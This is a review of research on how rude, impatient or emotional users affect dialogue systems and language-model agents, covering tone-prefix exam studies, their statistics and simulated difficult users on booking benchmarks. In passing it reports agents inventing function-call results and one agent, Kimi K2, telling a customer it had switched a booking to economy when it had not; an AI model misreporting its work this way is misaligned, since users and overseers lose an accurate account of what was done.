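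Paraphrasing reduced the model's accuracy at identifying the type of request from 97.1% to 90.9% on ATIS, but only from 98.8% to 98.5% on Snips. Its F1 score for finding slot values fell by less than two points on both. Replacing words with synonyms reduced accuracy on ATIS far more, from 96.9% to 57.6%. One reason is that the model had learned to associate "flight" with questions about flights and "plane" with questions about types of aircraft, so it misidentified requests that used "plane" to mean a flight. Krone and colleagues attribute the difference between the datasets to the narrow range of phrases in ATIS, which has about half as many different words outside the slot values as Snips.

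They also put every request in capitals, as an angry customer might, without changing the words, none of which was rude. Accuracy at identifying the type of request fell from 98.8% to 73.1% on ATIS and from 99.0% to 23.3% on Snips. The model failed because its software split unfamiliar capitalised words into fragments, such as "W", "O", "U" and "LD" for "would". A researcher who tested angry messages written in capitals, without a control for the capitals, might have blamed the drop on the anger.

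Human rewording may also be harder for a system to handle than a model's paraphrases. Liu and colleagues had people express 120 combinations of requests in their own words, twice each, and BERT's F1 on these 240 utterances was 65.22. People spoke their requests, so speech recognition errors complicate the comparison. Still, the researchers linked 44% of BERT's mistakes to varied language, more than to speech or to noise such as misspellings.

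### Whether the systems had already seen the originals

Some of the drop could also come from familiarity with the original dialogues. A system that trained on them has already seen the users' exact words and the clerks' replies, so it could score lower on any rewrite, even a polite one.

Hu and colleagues describe their sample as coming from MultiWOZ 2.2 without naming a portion of it. Their table of domains suggests that they used the training portion. It lists 3,836 restaurant dialogues as 45.5% of MultiWOZ 2.2 and 3,369 hotel dialogues as 39.9%, which allows the total to be estimated:

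3,836 ÷ 0.455 ≈ 8,431

3,369 ÷ 0.399 ≈ 8,444

Allowing for rounding in all the percentages, the total must be between 8,434 and 8,440. This matches the training portion of MultiWOZ, which has about 8,438 dialogues, rather than the full dataset, which has more than 10,400. The domain counts also fit the training portion. *Slot Self-Attentive Dialogue State Tracking* (2021) lists 3,813 restaurant dialogues in the training portion of earlier versions, and its figures for all three portions add up to 4,688.

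Some of the rewritten dialogues come from the training set. Hu and colleagues rewrote 107 hospital dialogues, and *Learning to Memorize in Neural Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems* (2019) notes that hospital dialogues appear only in that set. The table might describe the training portion even if Hu and colleagues also rewrote dialogues from elsewhere. Either way, at least 573 of the rewritten dialogues lie outside the official test set.

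The systems had probably trained on many of the original dialogues. Hu and colleagues used published versions of AuGPT and PPTOD that were already trained, so they could not have kept the originals of the rewritten dialogues out of the training data. For the other four systems, they describe training on MultiWOZ 2.2 and do not mention leaving any dialogues out.

However, the scores show little sign of memorisation. All six systems' Combined scores were 4.7 to 9.8 points lower on the originals than on MultiWOZ's official test set. A system that had memorised the clerk's replies should also have a much higher BLEU score on the originals than on the test set. BLEU was only 0.5 to 1.7 points higher for LABES, UBAR and AuGPT, and slightly lower for the other three.

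These results make word-for-word memorisation unlikely, but familiarity could still have helped a little. The originals may be harder than the test set, which contains only dialogues in which the human clerk fully succeeded. The test set also has no hospital dialogues, which make up 6.8% of the rewritten corpus. If DAMD had failed all of them and otherwise matched its test-set Inform score of 81.8, it would have scored 76.2, which is below its actual score of 78.2.

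PPTOD's scores fit the familiarity explanation best. Its Inform score was almost as high on the originals (82.3) as on the test set (83.4), then fell furthest on the rewrites. But AuGPT, which also came already trained, dropped from 83.1 on the test set to 75.6 on the originals and lost only 3.4 more points on the rewrites. PPTOD may also have scored well on the originals by chance, which would understate its drop from the test set to the originals and overstate its drop on the rewrites.

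The published study therefore can't show how much familiarity contributed. If the corpus keeps MultiWOZ's dialogue identifiers, comparing them with the official lists would show which dialogues came from the training portion. The effect could then be measured directly by retraining the systems without those dialogues.

New studies can reduce the problem by rewriting only dialogues from the official test set. This may not be enough for current language models, which could have been trained on the test set because MultiWOZ has been public since 2018. Neutral rewrites still help in that case, since the model is unlikely to have been trained on either the neutral or the harsh version.

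## Rude versions of exam questions given to language models

Much of the recent work on rudeness gives language models a simpler test than Hu and colleagues gave their six systems. Researchers take exam questions with known answers, ask them in several tones, and count the correct answers. The test needs no database or recorded clerk, so it is easy to repeat on any new model. The results conflict, and *Agentic Large Language Models*, an overview from October 2026, finds no stable relationship between tone and performance.

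### Fifty questions in five tones

Dobariya and Kumar (2025), in *Mind Your Tone*, found that rudeness helped. They had ChatGPT write 50 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, science and history, then varied the tone by adding a sentence before each question. A very polite version might begin "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?", and a very rude one "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?" The neutral version had no added sentence. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, took each version of the test ten times.

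The model's average accuracy was 80.8% on the very polite versions, 82.2% on the neutral ones and 84.8% on the very rude ones. Each question is worth two percentage points, so the model answered two more questions correctly, on average, in the very rude versions than in the very polite ones.

Dobariya and Kumar (2026) ran the same questions again in February 2026 for a second paper, *Mind Your Tone*. GPT-4o scored 82.2% with very polite prefixes and 82.6% with very rude ones, while the neutral versions scored lowest at 80.4%. Very polite questions did significantly better than neutral ones (p = 0.023), whereas in 2025 they had done significantly worse (p = 0.002). OpenAI may have changed the model, or the settings may have differed, but either way the original result is a poor guide to how people should address GPT-4o.

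Three newer models also took the 50-question test. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-nano got at least 97% right in every tone, which left almost no room for a difference (a ceiling effect). Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ranged from 84% on neutral questions to 92% on very rude ones, a gap of four questions.

### 570 questions and seven tones

The same paper used 570 harder questions from MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 subjects, and added flattery and threats to the five tones. One threat was "If you don't get this question right, I will destroy you." Two months later, Kumar and Dobariya (2026), in *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models*, gave 570 MMLU questions to the same four models, with new prefixes and instructions to show their reasoning before answering. The table gives percent accuracy for three of the seven tones.

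| Model | Neutral (May) | Very rude (May) | Threatening (May) | Neutral (July) | Very rude (July) | Threatening (July) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3 | 81.2 | 79.3 | 87.8 | 88.2 | 88.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 82.4 | 78.0 | 71.2 | 86.4 | 87.0 | 86.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.4 | 90.0 | 90.7 | 90.1 | 87.7 | 88.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 70.9 | 67.0 | 64.2 | 88.2 | 86.0 | 87.0 |

On the 50 easy questions, GPT-5-nano had scored 99.6% in both the neutral and the very rude tone. On the harder questions in the May paper, its score fell by more than four points under insults and 11 under threats, while Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly better when threatened. By July, threats no longer lowered GPT-5-nano's score, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did best in the neutral tone.

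Hostility may not have caused the large drops in May. Flash Lite did even worse when flattered (60.5%) than when threatened. The paper's sample flatteries and threats are 21 to 31 words long, while neutral questions had no prefix, so any long, irrelevant opening might have had the same effect. A harmless prefix of equal length would have tested this. In July, every prefix was 18 to 25 words long and the large drops disappeared. This fits the length explanation, but the written-out reasoning could also explain the change.

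The July prefixes differ in instructions as well as tone. The rude one includes instructions to answer immediately and not "give any extra text", while the polite one includes a request to evaluate the question carefully. GPT-4o's answers were 17% shorter after the rude prefix than after the neutral one, but a polite request for brevity might also have shortened them.

The clearest loss in the July paper was Flash Lite's fall from 88.2% in the neutral tone to 85.3% in the rude one. Kumar and Dobariya count 25 questions that the model got right in the neutral tone and wrong in the rude one. The two scores imply that about eight went the other way, and McNemar's test gives p ≈ 0.005 for a split of 25 to 8, so the difference is unlikely to be chance. But in about 20 of the 25 cases the model chose a plausible wrong option, often after taking a shortcut in its reasoning, and the rude prompt's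 order to answer immediately is an obvious reason to take shortcuts.

### Why repeated runs can't replace questions

These papers report most of their differences as statistically significant, including those that later disappeared or reversed. The significance tests compared ten accuracy figures for one tone, one from each run, with ten for another. This shows whether a difference would recur if the same model answered the same questions again, but not whether it would recur with other questions.

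The problem is obvious with Flash Lite because its accuracy was the same in every run, so a difference of a single question would look completely certain. Dobariya and Kumar noticed this and compared Flash Lite's MMLU answers question by question instead, but they kept the run-based tests for the other three models.

The same change of wording can affect a model's accuracy very differently from one question to another. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini 198 graduate-level science questions, 100 times each, opening with either "Please answer the following question" or "I order you to answer the following question". GPT-4o's accuracy differed by 61 percentage points between the two wordings on one question, and by 63 points in the opposite direction on another. These differences largely cancelled out over the whole set. If a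 researcher happened to pick a few questions on which orders worked better, repeating them many times would make the result more precise but still misleading.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the uncertainty of an average score when a model answers each question several times. Applied to the difference between two tones, it becomes:

variance of the average difference = (variance between questions + variance between runs ÷ number of runs) ÷ number of questions

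More runs reduce only the second term in the brackets, while more questions reduce both. In Miller's worked example for a single score, ten runs instead of one would cut the variance by 60%, and unlimited runs would cut it by only 67%.

A rough calculation shows how many questions a study of tone needs. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, compare models with compressed versions of themselves, but their method also works for two tones. If tone has no effect on average, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the share of questions whose result changes, divided by the number of questions. Suppose the result changes on 10% of the questions:

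50 questions: √(0.10 ÷ 50) = 4.5 percentage points

570 questions: √(0.10 ÷ 570) = 1.3 percentage points

By this estimate, the four-point gap of 2025 is smaller than one standard error, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's 1.3-point gain under threats is about one standard error. A study would need nearly 2,000 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a real two-point drop.

These standard errors are unreliable for very small tests. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against relying on the central limit theorem with fewer than a few hundred questions. An exact test is safer, but it doesn't strengthen the 2025 rudeness result. If two questions improved under rudeness and none got worse, the p-value would be 0.5.

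GPT-5-nano lost 11 points under threats, or about 63 questions. If the ten-run averages are treated as single results, this loss is significant (p < 0.001) even assuming that the threats corrected every answer the model got wrong in the neutral tone. The threats therefore made MMLU questions harder for that model, although the July results suggest that the effect depends on the wording of the threat or on whether the model writes out its reasoning.

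### A larger test over questions

*Does Tone Change the Answer?* tested GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout on 1,446 questions in six subjects, using prefixes from the 2025 study. It handled repeated runs correctly by averaging the ten runs for each question before calculating confidence intervals over questions.

The six subjects were split evenly between the sciences and the humanities. Comparing three pairs of tones in each subject for three models gives 54 comparisons. Four were significant, with differences of 1.9 to 3.2 points, but chance alone would produce two or three at the 5% level. GPT-4o mini was less accurate on very rude questions than on neutral ones in philosophy, as was Llama 4 Scout in philosophy and law. GPT-4o mini also did worse on very polite philosophy questions than on neutral ones.

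Pooling the subjects into sciences and humanities left 18 comparisons, and three were significant. In the largest, Llama 4 Scout scored 1.9 points lower on humanities questions when the tone was very rude than when it was neutral. The confidence interval (0.7 to 3.1) is narrow enough that this difference would remain significant after a standard correction for 18 comparisons. None of the differences for Gemini were significant.

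This is reasonable evidence that rude prefixes slightly lower one model's accuracy on some subjects. It contradicts the idea that rudeness generally helps, since very rude versions scored higher in only five of the 36 comparisons that included them. But all three models are now old, and the experiment only tested adding a sentence before an unchanged question.

### Rewriting the whole question

A model can easily ignore a rude prefix because the question after it is just as clear. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write one-sentence prefixes expressing anger and five other emotions. Some of the prefixes were mildly rude to the assistant. They tested three models on six benchmarks and found mostly small changes in accuracy, though accuracy varied more on questions about social situations.

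The researchers also tested whether prefixes written by people would be more disruptive than GPT-4o's. Four graduate students wrote emotional sentences for 250 medical questions, and one model, Qwen3-14B, answered the 219 that the researchers could score. The results followed the same general pattern as with GPT-4o's prefixes. Stronger wording ("I am extremely angry") made little extra difference.

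In *TEMPER*, Dokme, Reichman and Heck (2026) rewrote the entire question. They trained a model to put emotion into arithmetic and science problems while keeping every quantity, and used it to produce six emotional versions of each of 900 problems. One problem asks how far Elvis is from home after driving west for five hours and east for eight. In the disgusted version, Elvis has to "slobber his way back east for another revolting 8 hours". A small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, solved the original but added the two distances in the disgusted version instead of subtracting them.

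Across 18 models, emotional rewrites typically lowered accuracy by 2 to 10 points, with smaller losses for the strongest models. Rewrites and prefixes can be roughly compared using Llama 3.3-70B, which both studies tested on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Zhao and colleagues found that GSM8K scores stayed especially close to normal with prefixes. Full rewrites lowered Llama's score by three to four points. Full rewriting is therefore probably the harder test, and prefix results may make models look more robust than they are.

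Dokme and colleagues included the controls that most studies of tone lack. Unemotional paraphrases of similar length changed accuracy by only about one point on average, in no consistent direction, and rewrites in archaic or bureaucratic language caused no drop. Unusual wording alone therefore doesn't explain why emotional rewrites lowered accuracy. The drop also wasn't specific to anger. Angry rewrites lowered accuracy by an average of 2.6 points, barely more than surprised (2.4) or joyful (1.9) ones, while disgusted rewrites lowered it by 6.4.

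For the strongest models, some of the loss may also come from errors introduced when the problems were rewritten. Dokme and colleagues had their model turn the emotional versions back into calm ones without showing it the originals. Across the 12 open models, this recovered most of the loss on GSM8K (78.6% on the originals, 73.5% on the emotional versions and 77.4% on the calm ones). But GPT-5.4 scored 97.0% on the originals and 95.8% on both the emotional and the calm versions. Calming the text should have helped if emotion had caused the drop. Perhaps a few problems lost information in the first rewrite, or the second rewrite introduced errors.

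*Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It* (Luo, Lu and Salam, 2026) reports a November 2026 test of eight models that accept speech, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and Muse Spark 1.3. A language model rewrote 400 exam questions and similar tasks as if the user were impatient and doubted that the assistant would answer carefully. The researchers removed 47 tasks after a check found that the rewrites had lost information, such as one of the answer options. These made up nearly 12% of the tasks, enough to produce a substantial false drop in scores if they had been kept.

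A speech program read both versions of the remaining 353 tasks aloud. Frustrated wording had little effect on accuracy, changing it by between −3.9 and +2.6 points depending on the model, and by less than one point for Gemini 3.8 Flash and Muse Spark 1.3. The models could often detect the frustration. When asked about the speaker's tone, they labelled 40% to 75% of the clips with frustrated wording as frustrated, even when the voice was neutral.

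These results make a large drop in scores from ordinary frustration unlikely in current models, but 353 tasks are too few to reliably measure a drop of two or three points. Luo and colleagues forbade insults, threats and deadlines in the rewrites. In the examples that Dokme and colleagues print, the emotion is directed at the story or a teacher, not at the assistant. Neither experiment shows how current models perform when a user insults the model in every part of a question.

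### What a single question leaves out

An exam question has to contain everything needed to answer it, but impatient users often leave something out, like the hotel guest who wrote "From the hotel. Where else?" The content check that Luo and colleagues used rejected rewrites that referred to "the same options as before", because a standalone question has no earlier options to refer to. In a conversation, an annoyed person might write this, and the system would have to work out which options the user meant.

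Single exam questions also end after the first answer, so GPT-4o only loses a point if it picks the wrong letter. A customer booked on the wrong train will complain, and the system then has to find its mistake, correct it and keep the details that were right. A model that answers rude exam questions perfectly could still apologise repeatedly without changing the booking, or abandon a correct answer because it angers the user.

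Some reactions take several turns to appear. *Gemma Needs Help* (2026) measured how much frustration language models expressed when a user kept rejecting their answers. In conversations that began with real users' requests, no model reached the study's threshold for strong negative emotion until the third turn. In longer, eight-turn conversations, the largest Gemma model passed that threshold more than 70% of the time. The study did not measure accuracy, but a test that stopped after one answer would have missed this change in tone. *No Universal Courtesy* (Mehta, Saxena and Chhikara, 2026) likewise found that the effect of politeness on the quality of replies depended on the earlier dialogue, the model and the language.

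Small losses in accuracy may also matter more in a conversation than in an exam, because a booking takes several turns and one serious error in any of them can make the booking fail. Most of these tests cannot detect a one-point drop.

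## Making the harsh user react to the system

A test of a whole conversation needs a user whose later messages depend on the system's earlier replies. In the rewrites that Hu and colleagues collected, the user can't react to the system because the writers finished every user turn before any system was tested.

### What goes wrong with a fixed transcript

Suppose a customer in a harsh rewrite demands a train from Norwich to Cambridge. The clerk in the original dialogue offered the 09:00 but didn't give the price, so the writer had the customer reply, "At last, that'll do. Two tickets, and what's the price, or do I have to beg?" Every system tested gets this line next, whatever it answered.

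| The system's reply | Next line in the transcript | What a customer might really write |
|---|---|---|
| Finds no trains | "At last, that'll do. Two tickets, and what's the price, or do I have to beg?" | "There's one every hour. Look again." |
| Offers the 09:00 at £24 | The same line | "Fine. Two tickets." |

The customer is pleased with a system that found nothing, and scolds one that has already given the price.

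The standard MultiWOZ procedure restores the recorded clerk's reply before the next turn. This hides any mismatch between the system's reply and the customer's next scripted line, so testers can't see whether the system would recover from its own mistake. If testers leave the system's replies in the conversation, the system has to answer a customer whose lines no longer make sense, and a low score may reflect that confusion more than the customer's rudeness.

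In a fixed transcript, the user is equally angry whether the system serves them well or badly. Good systems face more anger than real customers would show them, while bad systems never face a customer who gets angrier with each failed attempt. This can make harshness look either more or less harmful than it is.

### What a simulated user adds, and what it costs

A user simulator avoids the problem by writing each user turn during the conversation. It is usually a language model that receives the user's goal, a description of the style and everything said so far. If the system finds no trains, the simulated user can complain about that.

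A user who reacts to the system gives the tester less control. The user's words vary between systems and between runs of the same system, so each task needs several runs. Nobody can check the user's turns before the test, and the simulator may leave out a detail or invent one. In *COMPASS*, a travel-planning benchmark (Qin, Bai and colleagues, 2025), annotators reviewed 198 messages from simulated users and found invented facts in 6.1% of them. At that rate, about 27% of conversations with five user turns would contain an invented fact, if the errors are independent.

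Making the simulated user react to the system also makes the amount of anger depend on the system. Suppose anger makes each of two systems fail in an extra 20% of the conversations where it appears. If one system angers half its users and the other angers a tenth, their overall failure rates will rise by ten points and two points. That difference matters to a company choosing between them, but it doesn't mean that either handles anger better. Testers should therefore also report how often the simulated user became angry.

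*Controllable User Simulation* (2026) shows the problem with fixing a simulated user's final mood in advance. Simulated users conditioned to "end frustrated" did so in about 75% to 78% of conversations with each of four agents, roughly six times the human rate, so the test couldn't distinguish good agents from bad ones. The alternative is to set only the user's starting mood and patience, and let misunderstandings and long-winded replies reduce that patience.

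*EIBench* (2026) keeps running scores for the user's anger and trust. After each reply, the model simulating the user normally changes each score by up to eight points, and it is told to avoid large changes after a single nice line. The frustrated customer in *Context2Agent Bench* (2026) expresses annoyance but still answers direct factual questions, which helps keep the request intact.

Without such instructions, simulated users tend to be too polite for a harsh-user test. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* reports a politeness rate of 44% for a default simulator and 11% for people on the same tasks. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), GPT-4o's success rate fell from 50.0% to 46.7% when the simulated user was told to use words like "please" sparingly, but the comparison covered only 18 tasks, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

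### How Shim and colleagues built an impatient user

Shim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, combined reactive anger with a check on the request. They tested tool agents, which are language models that serve a user by calling software functions, such as a booking interface. The tasks came from MultiWOZ and from τ-bench, a benchmark of customer service in air travel and retail. The simulator works as follows:

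1. The program splits the user's goal into small pieces, such as "train, destination, Cambridge" and "train, arrive before, 09:15".
2. GPT-4.1-mini plays the user. After each message, a tracker that also uses a language model marks the pieces the user has now conveyed. If the user tries to leave early, the program adds the missing pieces to the message.
3. Another check stops the user from leaving before the agent has acted, for example by writing "go ahead and book it" and ending the conversation.
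4. Two kinds of event can make the user angry. Either the agent admits that it has failed or can't do something, or the user has supplied every piece and the agent still hasn't finished.
5. Each such event makes an outburst more likely. When one occurs, the program picks an insult, a threat or a demand to hurry at random. The user then stays cynical until the end.
6. After the conversation, GPT-4o-mini checks goal alignment. If the user has left out any piece, the program runs the conversation again until none is missing.

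A separate mode produces users who write too little. A language model rewrites their messages in the style of five real messages drawn at random from two collections of chatbot conversations. A request to reserve a train for two people might become "Book train, 2". The program also cuts some messages off in the middle, and the tracker marks the lost part as unsent so that the user will supply it later.

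Only 37 of 1,230 conversations (3.0%) failed the goal alignment check at first, and about half of those were false alarms, as when the checker didn't match "Wi-Fi" with "internet". Shim and colleagues had a graduate student judge 40 conversations, 20 aligned and 20 misaligned, and the student's judgements had a correlation of 0.77 with the checker's.

With 20 of each, a correlation of 0.77 corresponds to five disagreements, all in the same direction. They were probably false alarms too, which only cause an unnecessary rerun. The worse possibility is that the checker passed five conversations with missing details, a quarter of those it approved.

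### Impatience, apologies and small talk

Each agent attempted 89 MultiWOZ tasks and 157 τ-bench tasks four times. An attempt succeeded only if the database ended up in exactly the right state, so a wrong booking counted as a failure even if the conversation was pleasant. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded with cooperative users, impatient users, and users who kept talking about unrelated things. All five models date from 2024 or 2025.

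| Agent | MultiWOZ: cooperative | Impatient | Off-topic | τ-bench: cooperative | Impatient | Off-topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 92.7 | 90.7 | 89.3 | 45.5 | 45.1 | 39.5 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 23.6 | 26.7 | 9.8 | 12.0 | 8.8 | 6.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 77.8 | 69.4 | 57.3 | 41.4 | 37.6 | 32.3 |
| Qwen3-30B | 48.3 | 41.0 | 27.2 | 27.9 | 24.8 | 20.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.6 | 47.5 | 49.4 | 21.8 | 17.8 | 14.7 |

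On MultiWOZ, Llama-3.1-70B scored 15 points lower with impatient users and GPT-4.1-mini two points lower, while GPT-4.1-nano scored three points higher. If the runs are independent, the standard errors of these differences are about four, two and three points, respectively. Llama's drop is therefore almost certainly real, while the other two changes could be due to chance. On τ-bench, all five scores fell, but none by as much as two standard errors.

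Further runs support this reading of GPT-4.1-nano's gain. The agents normally had 30 steps per conversation, where a step is a function call or a message to the user. With 50 steps, GPT-4.1-nano fell from 22.5% with cooperative users to 19.4% with impatient ones. Shim and colleagues also added 143 simpler MultiWOZ tasks with only one kind of booking. On this larger set, GPT-4.1-nano lost two points. GPT-4.1-mini fell from 94.0% to 89.2%, which makes it less robust than the main result suggests.

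All five agents apologised much more to impatient users. On MultiWOZ, the share of messages with an apology rose from 16% to 35% for Llama and from 3% to 25% for Qwen3-30B. Shim and colleagues suspect that apologies use up steps and the delay angers the user further, which prompts more apologies. Agents did run out of steps more often, and the share of Llama's MultiWOZ conversations that failed this way rose from 22% to 35%.

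But apologies can't be the whole explanation. GPT-4.1-nano apologised most, in 36% of its messages, and its score did not fall in the main test. Raising the limit to 50 steps only reduced Qwen3-30B's loss from 7.3 points to 6.8. The simulated user also gets angry when an agent admits failure, so an agent that often fails will both apologise more and face more anger. Some agents also made other kinds of mistakes. Qwen3-235B invented the results of function calls 0.57 times per conversation with impatient users and 0.33 times with cooperative ones. Repeating the test with agents instructed not to apologise would show how much the apologies matter.

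Off-topic talk lowered success more than impatience did in every case except Llama on MultiWOZ. Averaged over the five agents and two benchmarks, success fell by 29.1% with off-topic users and 10.6% with impatient ones, relative to cooperative users. The off-topic users also complained when an agent ignored their remarks. GPT-4.1-nano drew the most complaints, and the share of its MultiWOZ conversations that ran out of steps rose from 15% to 44%.

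Anger did more harm when combined with short or unfinished messages. GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in 90.7% of MultiWOZ conversations with impatient users and 88.2% with users who sent incomplete messages, but only 80.1% when users showed both behaviors. When Shim and colleagues described the same combination in a prompt, without the tracker and triggers, the model succeeded in 92.4%, so a simple prompt can make an agent look more robust than it is.

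### Steering the user model from the inside

He, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Impatient Users Confuse AI Agents*, used a different method, TraitBasis, to change the simulated user. Each layer of a language model represents every token (a word or part of one) as a long list of numbers called a hidden state. TraitBasis finds a direction in these numbers that corresponds to impatience and shifts the hidden states in that direction.

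To find the direction, the researchers take four pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answer the same prompt with the same intent, but one is much more impatient. The researchers run each conversation through the model and average the hidden states over its tokens, which gives one list of numbers per conversation and layer. The trait vector is the average difference:

trait vector = average over the four pairs of (impatient average − calm average)

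Subtracting removes much of what the two replies share, such as their topic, and averaging over four pairs reduces the effect of accidental differences. As the model writes the user's messages, the program changes the hidden state at the chosen layer:

new hidden state = old hidden state + α × trait vector

A larger α makes the user more impatient. Five annotators chose the layer by comparing conversations steered at different layers. Vectors for different traits can be added, for example to make a user both impatient and sceptical.

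He and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, and compared it with three other ways of producing a difficult user. They prompted GPT-4.1, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on about 13,000 examples covering all traits, and trained a separate add-on (a LoRA adapter) for each trait. Human annotators picked the more realistic of two conversations, and the researchers used these choices to give each method an Elo rating, as in chess. The annotators also judged whether the trait had faded by the end of a ten-turn conversation.

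| Method | Realism (Elo rating) | Conversations in which the trait faded |
|---|---|---|
| TraitBasis | 1,624 | 22.9% |
| Fine-tuning on all traits | 1,561 | 65.7% |
| Prompting | 1,530 | 94.3% |
| One adapter per trait | 1,285 | 86.0% |

TraitBasis's lead in realism over ordinary fine-tuning is uncertain. The margins of error are more than 40 points on each rating, and a Claude model that judged the same conversations preferred fine-tuning. TraitBasis's advantage in keeping traits from fading is much clearer. This matters because a prompted user who starts out furious and soon calms down makes the later part of a test too easy. However, part of the advantage over prompting could come from the models, because the prompted user was GPT-4.1 and the steered one was Llama.

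### Whether withheld details explain the drops

He and colleagues used the steered users to extend τ-bench into τ-Trait, a benchmark that adds 35 tasks in telecom and telehealth. They tested models from 2024 and 2025. The table shows the percentage change in scores when the user became impatient.

| Agent | Airline | Retail | Telecom and telehealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −4.4 | −25.9 | −16.9 |
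| Kimi K2 | −6.2 | −31.2 | −14.7 |
| GLM-4.5 | −12.8 | −2.6 | −3.9 |
| GPT-5 | −22.5 | −62.6 | −11.5 |

The average of these twelve changes is −18%. Confused users caused slightly larger drops, averaging 22%, while sceptical and incoherent users caused smaller ones. In their summary, He and colleagues give 46% as the largest drop, although GPT-5 dropped 62.6% in retail.

GPT-5's result is surprising because impatient users barely hurt the weaker GPT-4.1-mini on τ-bench in Shim et al.'s test. The tasks overlap heavily, but Shim et al. reran every conversation in which the simulated user had failed to convey a detail. He et al. measured how realistic, intense and stable the simulated traits were and how easily they combined, but none of these measures shows whether the user conveyed the whole request.

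An example from He and colleagues gives reason for concern. A customer wants to downgrade several flights from business class to economy. The standard user cooperates, and Kimi K2 succeeds. The user steered to be sceptical asks "Why should I even bother giving you all these details?" and provides only a user ID. The researchers acknowledge that this user withholds information but say that an agent can get it by persisting.

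A real customer might withhold details, and a good agent should keep asking for them. But if the steered user never supplies a necessary detail in 18% of otherwise successful conversations, those failures alone would produce the average drop for impatience. Shifting a small model's hidden states away from their usual values could also make it stop following instructions. Adding a random vector of the same size would test for this, since any drop it caused couldn't come from impatience.

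Withheld details don't explain every error, though. In the same example, Kimi K2 is plainly at fault when it eventually changes a booking with the cabin still set to "business" but reports that it has switched the customer to economy.

He and colleagues also used steered models to rewrite 200 multi-turn function-calling tasks from another benchmark, the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard. GPT-4o lost 41% of its score when the rewrites were impatient and 64% when they were sceptical, while Kimi K2 lost 48% and 80%. The researchers kept the intent of each task, but no user was there to supply a missing detail if the agent asked. If some rewrites dropped such details, that could explain the larger losses, so people should try to solve a sample of the rewritten tasks before anyone attributes the losses to tone.

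The authors work at Collinear AI, which works on testing AI agents and so has a commercial interest in showing that agents are fragile. This is a reason to want an independent replication with a goal alignment check, especially for the 62.6% drop.

### Nine styles of traveller

COMPASS tested a wider range of users. GPT-5 played travellers with nine communication styles, including effusively polite, apologetic, suspicious and businesslike. One traveller started out patient but swore and made threats as soon as the agent fell short. The agents had to solve 281 travel planning tasks. Qin and colleagues counted a task as a success if the agent's plan was among the best 5% of plans that met all the traveller's requirements.

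Qin and colleagues measured how much style mattered by calculating each agent's success rate in each of the nine styles, then dividing the standard deviation of those rates by their mean. By this measure, GPT-5 varied the least and Qwen3-8B the most, and they concluded that GPT-5 was the most consistent across styles.

But the 281 tasks are split among nine styles, so each style has only about 31. If each task ran once, an agent with an overall success rate p would typically have a spread of about √((1 − p) ÷ (31 × p)) even if style made no difference. GPT-5 succeeded in about 55% of tasks, so its expected spread is √(0.45 ÷ 17.05), or 16%. The same calculation works for six other models whose overall success rates can be estimated from the paper.

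| Agent | Observed spread | Spread expected from chance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 29% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 26% |
| Qwen3-14B | 30% | 40% |
| Qwen3-32B | 39% | 38% |
| Qwen3-8B | 43% | 42% |

Chance could account for nearly all of the observed spread. GPT-5 probably looks most consistent because it succeeds most often, which makes the expected spread smaller. The result is therefore no evidence that any of these models, which date from 2024 and 2025, performs worse with aggressive travellers, but 31 tasks per style are too few to rule out a considerable drop. Giving every agent the same tasks in both the aggressive and the businesslike style would be more informative.

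A clearer pattern in Qin and colleagues' results was that agents found the best plans less often when travellers took more turns to reveal all their requirements. Like the damage from off-topic talk and confusion, this suggests that agents have more trouble with users who are hard to get information from than with users who are merely unpleasant.

### Tests of newer agents

In *AgentWorld*, Agarwal, Das and colleagues at PayPal (2026) tested a working customer support agent built on GPT-5.2. They simulated users with four personalities and had each attempt four or five tasks, such as cancelling a pending payment, 16 times per task. The agent succeeded in all 64 runs with impatient users, 75 of 80 with aggressive users, 77 of 80 with analytical users and 78 of 80 with anxious users.

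These differences amount to a few runs. The impatient user also skipped the task of checking whether a refund was possible, and the other three each had at least one failure on that task. Agarwal and colleagues had no neutral user for comparison and haven't checked that the personalities they tested behave like real people. Still, the results show no large effect of aggression on simple support tasks.

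Results from a single conversation can also be misleading. A language model that judged single runs marked the agent as failing to fetch recent transactions for both the impatient and the aggressive user. In the 16 reruns, the agent completed that task every time with the impatient user and 14 times with the aggressive one.

*τ-Emotion-Bench* (Singh, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) uses harder tasks and lets the user leave. It has 580 tasks in ten domains. Each user has one of 22 emotions, from annoyance to relief, and users also vary in politeness, urgency and trust. If an agent keeps asking unnecessary questions, the user may give up, and the task then counts as a failure even if the agent would have finished it. This penalises an agent for wasting an impatient customer's time, which a fixed transcript can't do.

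GLM-5.3, a 2026 model, succeeded in 78.6% of runs when GLM-5.2 simulated the user, and it completed 66.5% of tasks in all three attempts. When an older Qwen model simulated the user on the same benchmark, GLM-5.3 completed only 31.7% of tasks in all three attempts, less than half as many. The best agent with the Qwen user, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, completed 32.2%. Singh and colleagues report these scores only for emotional users, so the failures could come from the tasks, the simulator or the emotions. Testing a calm user with the same tasks and simulator would isolate the effect of emotion.

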